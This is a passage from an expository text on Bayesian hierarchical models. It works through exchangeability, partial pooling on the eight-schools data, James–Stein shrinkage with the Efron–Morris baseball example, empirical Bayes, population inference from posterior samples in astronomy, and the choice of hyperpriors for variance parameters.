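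The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s what this judgement implies. His theorem concerned sequences of successes and failures, and later mathematicians extended it to other quantities. If the judgement would still hold however many further schools joined the study, the joint prior must have the form

p(θ₁, …, θ_J) = ∫ p(θ₁ | φ) · … · p(θ_J | φ) p(φ) dφ,

where φ describes a population of effects. Anyone who considers the schools exchangeable in this sense must therefore reason as if the effects were independent draws from one population, with some uncertainty about what that population looks like. In the two-level model φ is the pair (μ, τ).

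The theorem does not require the population to be normal, so the bell shape in the second part of the model is an extra assumption. The condition about further schools is needed because two schools' effects can be exchangeable without fitting the formula, as when the schools share a fixed budget and one's gain is exactly the other's loss. Independent N(0, 40²) priors for every school do fit the formula, but an analyst who uses them learns nothing about one school from the others, as with a known success rate for patients.

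### The estimate for one school

If μ and τ were known, the posterior for each school would follow from the normal formula in the first section, with μ in place of zero:

posterior mean of θⱼ = μ + (yⱼ − μ) · τ²/(τ² + sⱼ²).

The fraction is the share of the school's distance from the mean that remains in its estimate. The average of the eight estimates, weighted by 1/sⱼ², is 7.7 points. With μ at 7.7 and a spread of 5, the fraction for school A is 25/250 and its estimate is 9.7. With a spread of 10, the fraction is 100/325 and the estimate is 13.9.

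The hierarchical model pulls a group's average more strongly toward the overall mean when that average is noisier. Lecture slides from Duke University fit the model to test scores from many schools and find a mean of 48.1, with a standard deviation of 9.2 among pupils at the same school and 5.0 between schools. If the pupils tested at a school average 60, the model's estimate for the school is 55.2 when five pupils were tested and 58.8 when thirty were.

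When τ is zero, the formula gives every school the same estimate, 7.7, which is complete pooling. As τ goes to infinity, each school keeps its own estimate, which is no pooling. Values of τ in between give partial pooling, or shrinkage. Giving each school a separate flat prior is equivalent to no pooling, and therefore to assuming that the schools could differ by any amount.

### Averaging over the mean and the spread

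In practice μ and τ are unknown, and the analyst averages the formula over their posterior. Gelman, Carlin and colleagues (2003), in *Example of computation in R and Bugs*, an appendix to a standard textbook, set out the steps. For a given τ, each yⱼ varies around μ with variance sⱼ² + τ², so the best estimate of μ is the average weighted by 1/(sⱼ² + τ²). Call it m, and call its variance V, which is one over the sum of those weights. With the flat hyperprior, the posterior density of τ is proportional to

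√V · ∏ⱼ (sⱼ² + τ²)^(−1/2) · exp( −(yⱼ − m)² / (2(sⱼ² + τ²)) ).

The program calculates this density on a fine grid of τ values from 0 to 40 and draws one value with probability proportional to the density. It then draws μ from N(m, V) and each θⱼ from its own normal posterior, and repeats these draws a thousand times. The draws for school A come from its posterior and reflect the uncertainty about μ and τ.

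For the eight schools, the density is highest at τ = 0. As a fraction of that peak, it is 0.80 at τ = 5, 0.40 at 10, 0.15 at 15 and 0.05 at 20. Small values of τ have the highest density because the estimates differ less than we would expect from their errors alone. If all the schools had the same true effect, the estimates' squared distances from 7.7, each divided by sⱼ², would add up to about 7 on average, but here they add up to 4.7. The errors are so large, though, that τ = 10 remains quite plausible.

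| School | Estimate | Standard error | Spread 5, μ = 7.7 | Spread 10, μ = 7.7 | Full posterior mean | Full posterior 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 11.0 | −2 to 31 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.4 | −5 to 20 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 5.5 | −12 to 20 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 | −6 to 21 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 | −10 to 16 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 5.6 | −8 to 18 |
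| G | 18 | 10 | 9.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | −2 to 25 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.0 | −7 to 25 |

The last two columns show the results Gelman, Carlin and colleagues obtained from 1,500 simulated draws. Their posterior mean for μ is 7.5, with a 95% interval from −3 to 19, and their median for τ is 4.9, with an interval from 0.2 to 21. Simulation error affects the first decimal place and sometimes more. Röver (2025), in *An introduction to meta-analysis using the bayesmeta package*, used unrounded data and got 8.1 for μ and a median of 5.2 for τ.

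School A's estimate falls from 28 to 11, and the probability that its true effect exceeds 28 falls from one half to about 4%. School G, whose raw estimate was 10 points lower than A's, ends up only one point lower because its standard error is smaller. For a ninth school that nobody has studied, Röver reports a predicted effect with a mean of 8.1 and a 95% interval from −13 to 29. This distribution is the estimated prior, which comes from the other schools' results and is much narrower than the default N(0, 40²).

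The amount of pooling depends on the data. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, fitted the same kind of model to average mathematics scores in American states. True differences between states are large compared with the standard errors, so the model hardly moved the estimates and supported more confident comparisons than the official report, which had corrected for multiple comparisons. They then simulated eight schools 1,000 times, with a true spread of 5 and the standard errors in the table. With the usual method, 6.7% of the comparisons between schools were significant, and 64% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, only 0.5% were significant, and 73% of those had the right sign.

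### Three or more means

So far the case for pooling has relied on the schools being exchangeable, but a theorem Charles Stein proved in the 1950s supports pooling without any prior. Suppose we measure each of k unknown means θ₁, …, θ_k once, with a normal error of standard deviation 1, and want to estimate them all with a small total squared error. If we use the raw measurements as our estimates, the expected total squared error is k. Stein showed that when k is at least 3, another estimator has a lower expected total whatever the true means are.

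It helps to see first why some shrinking must be good. Multiply every measurement xᵢ by the same constant c. The expected total squared error is then

c²k + (1 − c)² Σθᵢ²,

where the first term comes from noise and the second from moving the estimates off target. The best c is Σθᵢ²/(Σθᵢ² + k), which is always below 1. The difficulty is that it depends on the unknown θᵢ. But Σxᵢ² averages Σθᵢ² + k, so the measurements themselves give an estimate of the denominator. With one or two means that estimate is too poor to help, and with three it becomes good enough.

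In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple formula. With S = Σxᵢ², it is

estimate of θᵢ = (1 − (k − 2)/S) · xᵢ.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an upper limit on the estimator's expected total error, k − (k−2)²/(k − 2 + Σθᵢ²). The limit for the hundred quantities whose sum of squares the flat prior badly overestimated is as follows.

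| Size of each true value | Expected total squared error, raw measurements | Expected total squared error, James–Stein (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 90.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 99.0 |

The formula can shrink toward any fixed guess instead of zero. If the guess is bad, Σθᵢ² measured from it is large and the gain almost disappears, but the expected total squared error never exceeds that of the raw measurements. If S is less than k − 2, the factor becomes negative and reverses the sign of every estimate. Efron and Morris recommend replacing a negative factor with zero, which lowers the expected error further.

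The theorem applies only to the total, so it does not guarantee a better estimate of any one group's mean.

### Eighteen batters

Efron and Morris wanted to show that shrinkage gives a large gain in practice, contrary to the statistician John Tukey's view that the gain would not exceed ten percent. They took 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times by early in the 1970 season and predicted each player's batting average for the rest of the season in two ways. One prediction was the player's average so far, and the other shrank that average toward the average of all 18.

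They first rescaled the averages so that the chance variation in 45 attempts had a standard deviation of about 1 for every player. Because they also estimated the common mean, the constant k − 2 became k − 3. The shrinkage factor was 0.209, so each player's estimate kept about a fifth of its distance from the group mean.

| Player | Average after 45 attempts | Shrunken estimate | Average over the rest of the season |
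|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, and shrinking gave the closer prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Predicting the group average for every player would have given 5.66, so most of the gain came from the common mean, and knowing who had started well added little after 45 attempts.

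One good result with 18 players is weak evidence that the method works on other data, and Efron and Morris say they chose their examples because they expected it to work on them. They did include Roberto Clemente, whom they already knew to be an exceptional hitter, as a case they expected to be unfavourable. They also estimated the prevalence of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities of El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate, 29% above what its age structure predicted, had a standard error of 30 percentage points, and its estimate fell to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest rate, at 21% with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19% and became the highest. Shrinkage can therefore change the ranking of groups, as well as the distances between them, when their standard errors differ.

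### Plugging in one prior or averaging over many

If the true means follow N(0, τ²), the posterior mean of θᵢ is (1 − 1/(1 + τ²))·xᵢ. The measurements then have variance 1 + τ², and (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²). Substituting this estimate into the posterior mean gives the James–Stein formula. Methods that estimate the prior from the data and then treat it as known are called empirical Bayes.

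Estimating the prior adds less error as the number of groups grows. If τ = 1 and raw measurements have an average squared error of 1 per group, an analyst who knows τ can reduce that error to 0.5. According to Efron and Morris's formula, the James–Stein estimator reduces it to 0.625 with eight groups and 0.51 with a hundred.

With few groups, a single best estimate of the prior can mislead. In the eight schools data, the most likely value of τ is zero. An empirical Bayes analysis that plugs in zero treats the schools' effects as certainly identical and estimates each at 7.7 with a standard error of 4.1, so the 95% interval for school A runs from about 0 to 16. The full hierarchical model gives school A an interval from −2 to 31, because it also gives weight to τ values of 5, 10 and 15, which fit the data almost as well. The same problem arose in variable selection, where the best-fitting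 inclusion rate could be exactly 1.

The full model is preferable when there are few groups. Empirical Bayes uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it, and the resulting overconfidence is small only when there are many groups. With hundreds of groups, the posterior for μ and τ is narrow, and both methods give nearly the same answers. Gelman (2004), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, says both methods appeal as more "objective" because data replace subjective information in setting the prior. That is true for μ and τ, but the analyst still chooses the normal shape and which groups to put together.

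### Taking out a default prior afterwards

Sometimes other people have already analysed each group with a default prior, and only their posteriors are available. Astronomers studying planets around other stars are often in this position. They use the small movements of a star to infer its planet's orbit, including the eccentricity e, which is 0 for a circular orbit and approaches 1 for a very elongated one. Estimates of e can't be negative, so measurement noise makes nearly circular orbits look elongated. The mean of a histogram of the best estimates is therefore too high, and adding more stars does not correct it.

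Hogg, Myers and Bovy (2010), in *Inferring the eccentricity distribution*, recover the population from posterior samples. Suppose each team used a default prior p₀(e) and published K samples from the posterior. Let f(e) be a candidate for the true distribution of eccentricities. Averaging f/p₀ over one star's posterior gives

∫ [p(D | e) p₀(e) / Z] · [f(e) / p₀(e)] de = (1/Z) ∫ p(D | e) f(e) de,

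where D is the star's data and Z a constant. The default prior cancels, and what remains is proportional to the probability of the data if f were the prior. In practice the average over the posterior is an average over its samples. Multiplying the results for all N stars gives the likelihood of f:

L(f) ≈ ∏ₙ (1/K) Σₖ f(eₙₖ) / p₀(eₙₖ).

Suppose an analysis with a flat default prior gave one planet four eccentricity samples, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If the population distribution is f(e) = 2(1 − e), which gives more weight to rounder orbits, the samples' weights are 1.9, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.2, with an average of 1.625. If f(e) = 2e, the average is 0.375. The planet's data are therefore more than four times as likely under the first population. Reweighting the samples by the first population also lowers the planet's mean eccentricity from 0.188 to 0.165.

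The method avoids combining all the posterior samples into one histogram, which Hogg and colleagues call tempting and always incorrect. Combining them this way counts the noise twice, as the flat prior did for the sum of squares. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 and the true values have a standard deviation of 5, the raw estimates have a standard deviation of 11.2 and the combined samples have one of 15.

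Hogg and colleagues tested the method on simulated planets, with 30 velocity measurements for each star. With either 300 or 30 planets, the inferred distribution was much closer to the true one than the histogram of best estimates was, and its mean was very close to the true mean. Using 50 samples per planet worked almost as well as using 100,000. For planets whose signal was weaker than the noise, the revised estimate was close to the population mean. They acknowledge that simulated data are an easy test, although the default priors for other orbital features were deliberately or unavoidably wrong and did little harm.

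They also assumed that one eccentricity distribution applies to all stars, whatever the planet's mass or period. *Orbital Eccentricities Suggest a Gradual Transition from Giant Planets to Brown Dwarfs* (2025) relaxes this assumption with real observations. It uses a similar method to infer separate distributions for five subsets of giant planets and brown dwarfs (objects between planets and stars in mass) to measure how eccentricity rises with mass.

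A flat prior does little damage in this role, because a later analyst can divide it out if the first team publishes its samples and states its prior. Hogg and colleagues consider a best estimate alone nearly useless. The flat prior must also be wide enough. If it excluded eccentricities above 0.5, reweighting the samples could not recover them.

### When the sampled averages are too noisy

The sums over samples are approximations, and their errors accumulate as catalogues grow. The average for one star is reliable if f resembles the default prior, but if f is much narrower, a few samples get most of the weight. Hogg and colleagues warned of this in 2010, and it is now a practical problem in gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers infer the population of merging black holes from around a hundred detections.

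Heinzel and Vitale (2025), in *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference*, work out how much information the Monte Carlo approximation loses. They measure this loss by the expected relative entropy between the exact and approximate population posteriors, and recommend keeping it below about 0.2 bits.

The estimated likelihood is also biased. Detectors miss faint events, so the likelihood of a candidate population includes a factor ξ^−N, where ξ is the fraction of that population's events that would be detectable and N is the number of detections. Researchers estimate ξ from simulated signals. Even if the estimate of ξ is right on average, the resulting ξ^−N is too large on average. With 100 detections and a random error of 1% in ξ, the likelihood is about two-thirds too high on average. The error varies between candidate populations, so the analysis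 is biased towards those whose ξ is least well estimated. Heinzel and Vitale derive a correction term for this bias.

In their examples, simple population models with a few parameters are much less sensitive to this noise than flexible ones. Strong assumptions about the population make the calculation stable, but they also determine what happens to an unusual group.

### Exceptional groups

The main objection to partial pooling is that it moves a truly exceptional group too far toward the rest. In the standard illustration, Clemente averaged .346 over the rest of the season, and shrinking changed a prediction that was .054 too high into one that was .056 too low. The James–Stein estimator lowers the total expected squared error, but Efron and Morris note that its expected squared error for a single mean can be as much as k/4 times that of the raw measurement, or more than four times for 18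 players.

Efron and Morris's remedy is to limit how far any estimate may move from the player's early average. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's estimate becomes .351, almost exactly right. But the limit also keeps estimates close to early averages that are misleading. Thurman Munson began at .178 and then hit .316, and the limit lowers his estimate from .244 to .218. Over all 18 players, it raises the total error from 5.01 to about 5.8. A looser limit reduces the total to about 4.5, but nobody could have known beforehand which limit would do best.

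A better answer is to use whatever marks the group as exceptional. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was a great hitter, so he was never exchangeable with the others. The model can allow for this by giving each group its own prior mean,

θⱼ ~ N(a + b·xⱼ, τ²),

where xⱼ is something known about group j, and a and b are further hyperparameters. Gelman and Hill, in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, give the example of schools, whose parameters can depend on the neighbourhood's socioeconomic status or on whether the school is public or private. If Clemente's earlier record had suggested .320, shrinking toward that figure with the same factor would have given about .337. The groups then need to be exchangeable only after allowing for xⱼ, which is a weaker and often more believable judgement.

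If a group differs from the others only in its estimate, the analyst can change the shape of the population distribution. A normal distribution makes very large effects practically impossible, so the model attributes most of an extreme estimate to noise. A t distribution has heavier tails, which make real outliers more plausible. Gelman, Carlin and colleagues show how to fit it to the eight schools data.

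A t-distributed population shrinks moderate estimates about as much as a normal one does, but it shrinks extreme estimates much less. Suppose a school's estimate has a standard error of 4 and the normal population has a standard deviation of 4. If the estimate is 8 points above the population mean, the most probable value for the school's true effect is 4 points above the mean, both with the normal population and with a t distribution that has four degrees of freedom and the same scale. If the estimate is 40 points above the mean, the most probable value is 20 points above it with the normal population and 38 with the t distribution.

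This helps only if the data can distinguish a group whose effect is truly unusual from one whose estimate is extreme by chance. Gelman, Hill and Yajima discuss an experiment on the effect of magnetic fields on chick brains at 38 frequencies, where the original researchers suspected that the effects fell into three clusters (large, moderate and zero). A model with clusters would suit that hypothesis better than a single normal population, but Gelman and his coauthors expect it would change the estimates little, because the errors are too large to show which frequency belongs to which cluster.

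With thousands of groups the shape matters more and the data say more about it. In gene studies, most genes may have no effect and a few a large one, and Hayashi (2025), in *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling*, considers the James–Stein estimator inappropriate for such mixtures. The alternative, which the statistician Bradley Efron developed in 2011, needs no formula for the population. If g(y) is the density of all the estimates and s the standard error, the posterior mean for an estimate y is

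y + s² · d/dy log g(y),

and a smooth curve through the histogram of estimates provides g. In the middle of a cluster the curve is flat and the estimate stays put, while on its slopes the estimate moves toward the peak. Hayashi extends this to posterior results from Bayesian models and finds that it works well in simulations with 1,000 data sets, 100 of which had a real effect. But Hayashi also reports Efron's warning that the correction is not very accurate for the most extreme estimates, such as those beyond the 99.9th percentile. Few estimates lie that far out, so the curve is least certain for the groups that the objection concerns.

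## Choosing the hyperprior, and where it fails

The eight-schools analysis used a flat hyperprior on the common mean μ and the spread τ. So even when we estimate the prior from the data, we still need a default to represent ignorance one level up. The choice rarely matters for μ, because most studies have enough data to estimate it under any reasonable default. It matters more for τ. Eight estimates with large errors contain little information about how much the true effects vary, so the prior on τ can change the results for every school.

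### A flat prior on log τ

The usual default for an unknown standard deviation is 1/τ, which is flat in log τ. It works for measurement error, because readings that differ show that the error isn't zero. But we never observe the schools' true effects. However much the eight estimates differ, noise alone could have produced the differences, so the likelihood stays above zero at τ = 0.

A prior that is flat in log τ has infinite mass near τ = 0, because log τ goes to minus infinity there. The likelihood stays positive as τ approaches 0, so the posterior also has infinite mass there and is improper whatever the data are. Gelman points out that cutting off the range of log τ doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then depends strongly on the lower limit.

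### How many groups a flat prior needs

A prior that is flat in τ causes no problem near zero, but it has infinite mass at large values, so the posterior is proper only if the likelihood of τ falls fast enough. As in the previous section, that likelihood is proportional to √V, where V is the variance of the estimated mean, times a factor (sⱼ² + τ²)^(−1/2) and an exponential for each of the J groups. When τ is large, √V grows like τ, each of the J factors shrinks like 1/τ, and the exponentials approach one. The likelihood therefore falls like 1/τ^(J−1), which has a finite integral at large τ only if there are at least three groups. A prior that is flat in τ² has a density proportional to τ, so the product of prior and likelihood falls like 1/τ^(J−2), and the posterior is proper only with at least four groups.

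With one or two groups, the flat prior on τ in effect makes τ infinite, so there is no pooling. Gelman finds this reasonable in one sense, because it agrees with Stein's result that, with fewer than three means, no estimator beats the raw measurements for every possible set of true values. But he also finds it awkward that the number of groups determines this before anyone has looked at the data.

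### The inverse-gamma default

For years many analysts gave τ² an inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior, with density proportional to

(τ²)^(−ε−1) · exp(−ε/τ²),

and a small ε such as 0.001. The examples that came with BUGS, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, did the same. The choice was convenient because, once the school effects are given, the posterior for τ² is again an inverse-gamma distribution, which makes simulation easy. When ε is small, this prior is almost flat in log τ, except that the exponential factor cuts it off very close to zero and makes it proper.

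Gelman compared the posteriors for τ in the eight schools under a flat prior and two inverse-gamma priors. The table shows the same calculation on a grid, along with the prior that is flat in τ².

| Prior | Median of τ | P(τ < 1) | P(τ > 5) | Estimate for school A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in τ² | 9.8 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 15 |
| Flat in τ | 5.2 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 11 |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on τ² | 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 8 |
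| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 8 |

The inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior puts 94% of its probability on spreads between 0.5 and 5 points, where the likelihood is nearly flat. The posterior is therefore nearly the same as the prior, which gives a spread below 1 point a probability of 0.37. Under both inverse-gamma priors, school A's estimate falls almost to the overall average of 7.7.

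The result from the inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior also depends on ε, here 0.001, which the analyst chose only because it was small. The posterior probability that τ is below 1 point is 0.50 with ε = 0.01, 0.60 with 0.001 and 0.76 with one in a million. Yet on a logarithmic scale this prior looks the flattest of the four. Berger, Bernardo and Sun add that the exactly flat prior on log τ at least alerts a careful analyst by giving no proper posterior, whereas the proper approximation hides the problem by giving a posterior that barely depends on the data.

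Inverse-gamma priors have some advantages when their parameters are sensible. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) compared them in simulations with half-t priors, which Gelman recommends. In most settings the half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread, but the inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with generally similar coverage.

### Three schools and a weakly informative prior

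Gelman then repeated the analysis with only the first three schools, whose estimates were 28, 8 and −3 points. The flat prior on τ needs at least three schools to give a proper posterior, and with only three the posterior has a very long right tail. Gelman considers 100 points a realistic upper limit for τ, but the posterior probability that τ is above 100 is 14%.

The remedy he proposes is a half-Cauchy prior, with density proportional to

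1 / (1 + (τ/A)²), for τ above zero.

Half of the half-Cauchy prior's probability lies below its scale A. Gelman set A to 25 points, a little more than he expected the spread to be.

| Three schools | Flat in τ | Half-Cauchy, scale 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of τ | 23 | 11 |
| P(τ > 50) | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| P(τ > 100) | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Estimate for school A | 21 | 17 |

Gelman calls a prior weakly informative if it is proper but deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. The half-Cauchy prior fits this description because it gives a 16% probability to spreads above 100 points, which nobody who knows the test would believe. With three schools, the prior density and the likelihood both fall as 1/τ² when τ is large, so very large values are improbable in the posterior. Because the prior's tail falls slowly, the posterior could still favor a large spread if many schools supported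 it. A half-normal prior's tail falls much faster and would keep the estimate lower despite such evidence. With all eight schools, the half-Cauchy prior gives a median of 4.8 for τ, close to the flat prior's 5.2.

The scale A still matters when there are three schools. With A = 10, the median of τ would be about 6.5 instead of 11, so the analyst must be able to justify A from knowledge of the test. Gelman regards any such prior as provisional and would change it if the posterior made no sense, since that shows the analyst knew something the prior left out. This is hard to reconcile with his warning against choosing a prior to suit the estimate. However, the range of SAT scores is known before any coaching begins, so an analyst can choose A in advance.

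Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default for a top-level spread, at least where a proper prior is necessary. Andrew Gelman has since moved to a half-normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which he favours in a 2018 post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*. This prior needs suitable units, because on the raw SAT scale it would nearly rule out a spread above 3 points.

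Some analysts want a single best estimate of τ instead of a posterior, but in the eight schools that estimate is zero. For this purpose, *Hierarchical priors*, a page in the manual for the Bayesian software Stan, recommends a prior proportional to τ·exp(−τ/A), with a fairly large A such as 10. This density is zero at τ = 0, so the estimate can't be exactly zero, though it can come close if the data support a small value. With this prior, the estimate for the eight schools is about 5.

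### Why no estimate of the spread is both unbiased and never negative

Gelman explains why the flat prior on τ tends to give estimates that are too high. If the true spreads across many studies are uniform between 0 and some limit, an analyst who uses that distribution as the prior is calibrated. Removing the limit adds weight only to values above it, which raises the estimate for every data set while the true spreads stay the same.

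Any unbiased estimator of τ must sometimes give negative values, which are impossible for τ. When τ is zero, an unbiased estimator must average zero over repeated data sets, and one that is never negative can do so only if it always equals zero. The same data sets are possible when τ is positive, so the estimator would equal zero then too, and it would be biased.

The same argument applies to τ². When all groups have the same standard error s, the usual unbiased estimate is the variance of the group estimates minus s². With five groups and τ = s, this estimate is negative in 26% of data sets, although a variance cannot be negative. Replacing the negative values with zero fixes this but raises the average estimate above the true value.

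### A prior on the prior on the prior

If τ's prior has a scale A, we could give A a prior too, and so on without end. The statistician I. J. Good, an early advocate of hierarchical priors, started from the thought that nobody's probability of rain tomorrow is exactly 0.304657. Any such number is uncertain, and so is any description of that uncertainty.

*Hierarchical Models and Information Measures* (Cozzi, 2010) describes a result, proved by Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot in 1981, that bears on when to stop adding levels to a hierarchical model. In such a model, each level depends only on the one directly above it, and the data depend only on the lowest. At each level, we can measure how far the data move the posterior from the prior, using relative entropy or any of a broad class of similar measures. Goel and DeGroot showed that this distance never increases as we go up, because the data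 reach a higher level only through the level below, and information cannot grow by passing through a noisy step.

For example, suppose that the top quantity follows N(0, 1), each of two lower quantities equals the one above it plus independent N(0, 1) noise, and we observe the lowest with another N(0, 1) error. On average, the observation provides 1 bit of information about the lowest quantity, 0.5 about the middle one and 0.21 about the top one. Goel added in 1983 that two different data sets lead to posteriors that are closer together at higher levels than at lower ones.

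The theorem does not hold for every measure of information. If we measure learning by the fall in variance, we can get a larger value at a higher level simply because its quantity has larger units. Cozzi notes that Goel and DeGroot's exceptions use measures of uncertainty rather than distances between distributions, but knows of no proof that using distances always rules out such exceptions.

The hyperprior matters less than the prior itself. School A's estimate ranges from 8 to 15 under the four hyperpriors in the first table, compared with 28 under a separate flat prior. But the theorem also implies that data do less to correct a bad prior at a higher level, as the inverse-gamma(1, 1) example shows. The last prior in the chain should therefore come from knowledge of the subject, or at least be one that can be replaced with barely any change in the answers. Stan's manual likewise advises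 using as much prior information as possible in hyperpriors.

Extra levels can't create information either. Cozzi shows that the data provide exactly as much information about all the levels together as about the lowest level alone. Averaging over everything above the school effects reduces any number of levels to one joint prior for those effects. Another level is worth adding only if it improves that joint prior, which usually requires several quantities at the current top level that can share a prior.

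Gelman gives an example from an agricultural type of experiment, with 50 measurements arranged in rows, columns and split plots. It has nine sources of variation, each with its own spread, and some of these spreads rest on only one or four independent comparisons. With a flat prior on each spread, the upper ends of their intervals are extremely high. Gelman then gave the nine spreads a shared half-Cauchy prior with an unknown scale A, which hardly changed most of the medians but sharply lowered the upper ends. The estimate of A was 1.8, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.1. Nine spreads provide some information about A, whereas the single spread in the eight schools example would have provided almost none.

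### Groups with several unknowns each

Matters get worse when each group has several unknown quantities. Suppose that each of m hospitals has k treatments, each with its own true average cost. The spread τ² then becomes a k × k covariance matrix V, which describes how much each cost varies between hospitals and how the costs vary together. Berger, Strawderman and Tang (2005), in *Posterior Propriety and Admissibility of Hyperpriors in Normal Hierarchical Models*, worked out exactly when common priors for V give a proper posterior. With a flat prior on the average costs, the conditions are:

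| Prior for V | Hospitals needed | With five treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2k + 2 | 12 |
| Jeffreys's prior for data observed directly | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Jeffreys's prior adapted to the hierarchical model | k + 1 | 6 |
| Hierarchical reference prior | 2 | 2 |

Berger, Strawderman and Tang had seen many analyses that used Jeffreys's unadapted prior, the counterpart of the flat prior on log τ, and they call this simply a mistake. The vague proper version of that prior, an inverse-Wishart distribution, puts almost all the posterior mass in a spike near V = 0.

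A proper posterior is only a minimum requirement. Two hospitals are too few to show how five costs vary together, so that estimate comes mostly from the reference prior. The prior can provide it because the directions in which the costs vary together have a bounded range, over which the prior is uniform and proper. With k costs, data are needed only for the k averages and the k spreads along those directions, and two hospitals provide 2k observations.

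The constant prior also implicitly favors unequal spreads along those directions. On the scale of the spreads, its density includes the differences between them as factors, so it gives little probability to spreads that are nearly equal. Both versions of Jeffreys's prior have the same factors, but the reference prior does not. Analysts often consider equal spreads a serious possibility, and statisticians have long known that the raw estimates of such spreads are too far apart.

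Berger, Strawderman and Tang choose among priors that give proper posteriors by asking whether the resulting estimates are admissible. An estimator is inadmissible if another has an expected squared error that is never larger and is smaller for some true values. Separate flat priors on three or more means fail this test, as the James–Stein estimator shows. A hyperprior that is too spread out fails for a similar reason, because it shrinks the estimates too little. By this standard the constant prior on V is far too diffuse, and a constant prior on the averages also fails unless k is 2. For a single quantity per group, Berger and Strawderman had already recommended a Jeffreys prior for the variance and a prior that shrinks the means in *Choice of hierarchical priors* (1996).

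Berger, Bernardo and Sun use the test to choose a prior on the boundary of admissibility, meaning one that is as diffuse as possible without making the estimates inadmissible. When each group has one quantity, they choose the prior that is flat in τ. Gelman reached the same default from experience with applied problems, but neither argument justifies using it with three groups.

### A reference prior one level up

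Berger, Bernardo and Sun also give a general recipe for a hyperprior:

1. Choose a family of proper priors for the parameters, with an unknown hyperparameter a.
2. Average the parameters out of the likelihood, which leaves the probability of the data given a alone.
3. Find the reference prior for a in that simpler model.
4. Average the family of priors over this reference prior for a.

They apply it to the problem of 1,000 cells, with a Dirichlet prior that adds a imaginary observations to each cell. Suppose we plan to make only two observations. Since the prior treats all cells alike, the data bear on a only through whether the two observations fall in the same cell. The probability that they do is (1 + a)/(1 + 1,000a), which falls from 1 to 1/1,000 as a grows. The recipe then amounts to Jeffreys's prior for this probability, cut off below 1/1,000. The resulting prior is proper, and its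 median for a is about 0.0009, close to the 1/1,000 they recommend as a fixed compromise.

The hyperprior is proper for any number of observations, which is unusual for a default on an unbounded quantity. It must be proper because the probability of the data does not approach zero as a grows, so an improper tail would make the posterior improper. But the recipe has the same weaknesses as the reference method. The hyperprior depends on the planned number of observations, and the analyst still chooses the family in the first step. When the model includes covariates, the recommended prior for their coefficients depends on the units of measurement, so Berger, Bernardo and Sun rescale the covariates before using it.

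### When there is little to pool

With a hundred groups, the choice of hyperprior makes almost no difference. If the true spread equals the standard error, priors flat in τ², flat in τ and flat in log τ (cut off close to zero) typically give estimates of τ that differ by about 4%. The choice matters more as the number of groups falls. Gelman expects the flat prior on τ to work well with five or more groups, and recommends a half-t prior, such as the half-Cauchy, with fewer.

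A hierarchical model cannot learn τ from a single group. When J = 1, √V cancels the only factor in the product in the likelihood for τ, and the exponential equals one because the estimate is its own average. The likelihood is then the same for every τ, so the posterior for τ is the prior. A hierarchical prior for one tutoring programme is therefore equivalent to an ordinary prior for the effect. The analyst can use similar programmes as the other groups, but the answer then depends on which ones count as similar. For example, the priors estimated from drug trials and from psychology replications shrank a barely significant result by very different amounts.

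Pooling also gives misleading estimates when the groups are not exchangeable. Suppose that coaching has no effect in four public schools and adds 20 points in four private schools, and that each estimate has a standard error of 10. A model that ignores the type of school estimates a spread of about 10 points around a mean of 10 and moves every school's estimate halfway to that mean. On average, the resulting estimates are 5 points too high for the public schools and 5 points too low for the private schools.

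If we know each school's type, we can treat schools as exchangeable only within their type. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, calls this partial exchangeability and derives hierarchical models from it. Each type then has its own mean, and the estimates are right on average. But the upper level of the model now has two types instead of eight schools, which is too few to estimate how much types differ. Each distinction that makes exchangeability more believable also leaves fewer groups to learn from, so an analyst who draws enough distinctions ends up with a single case and has to choose its prior directly.
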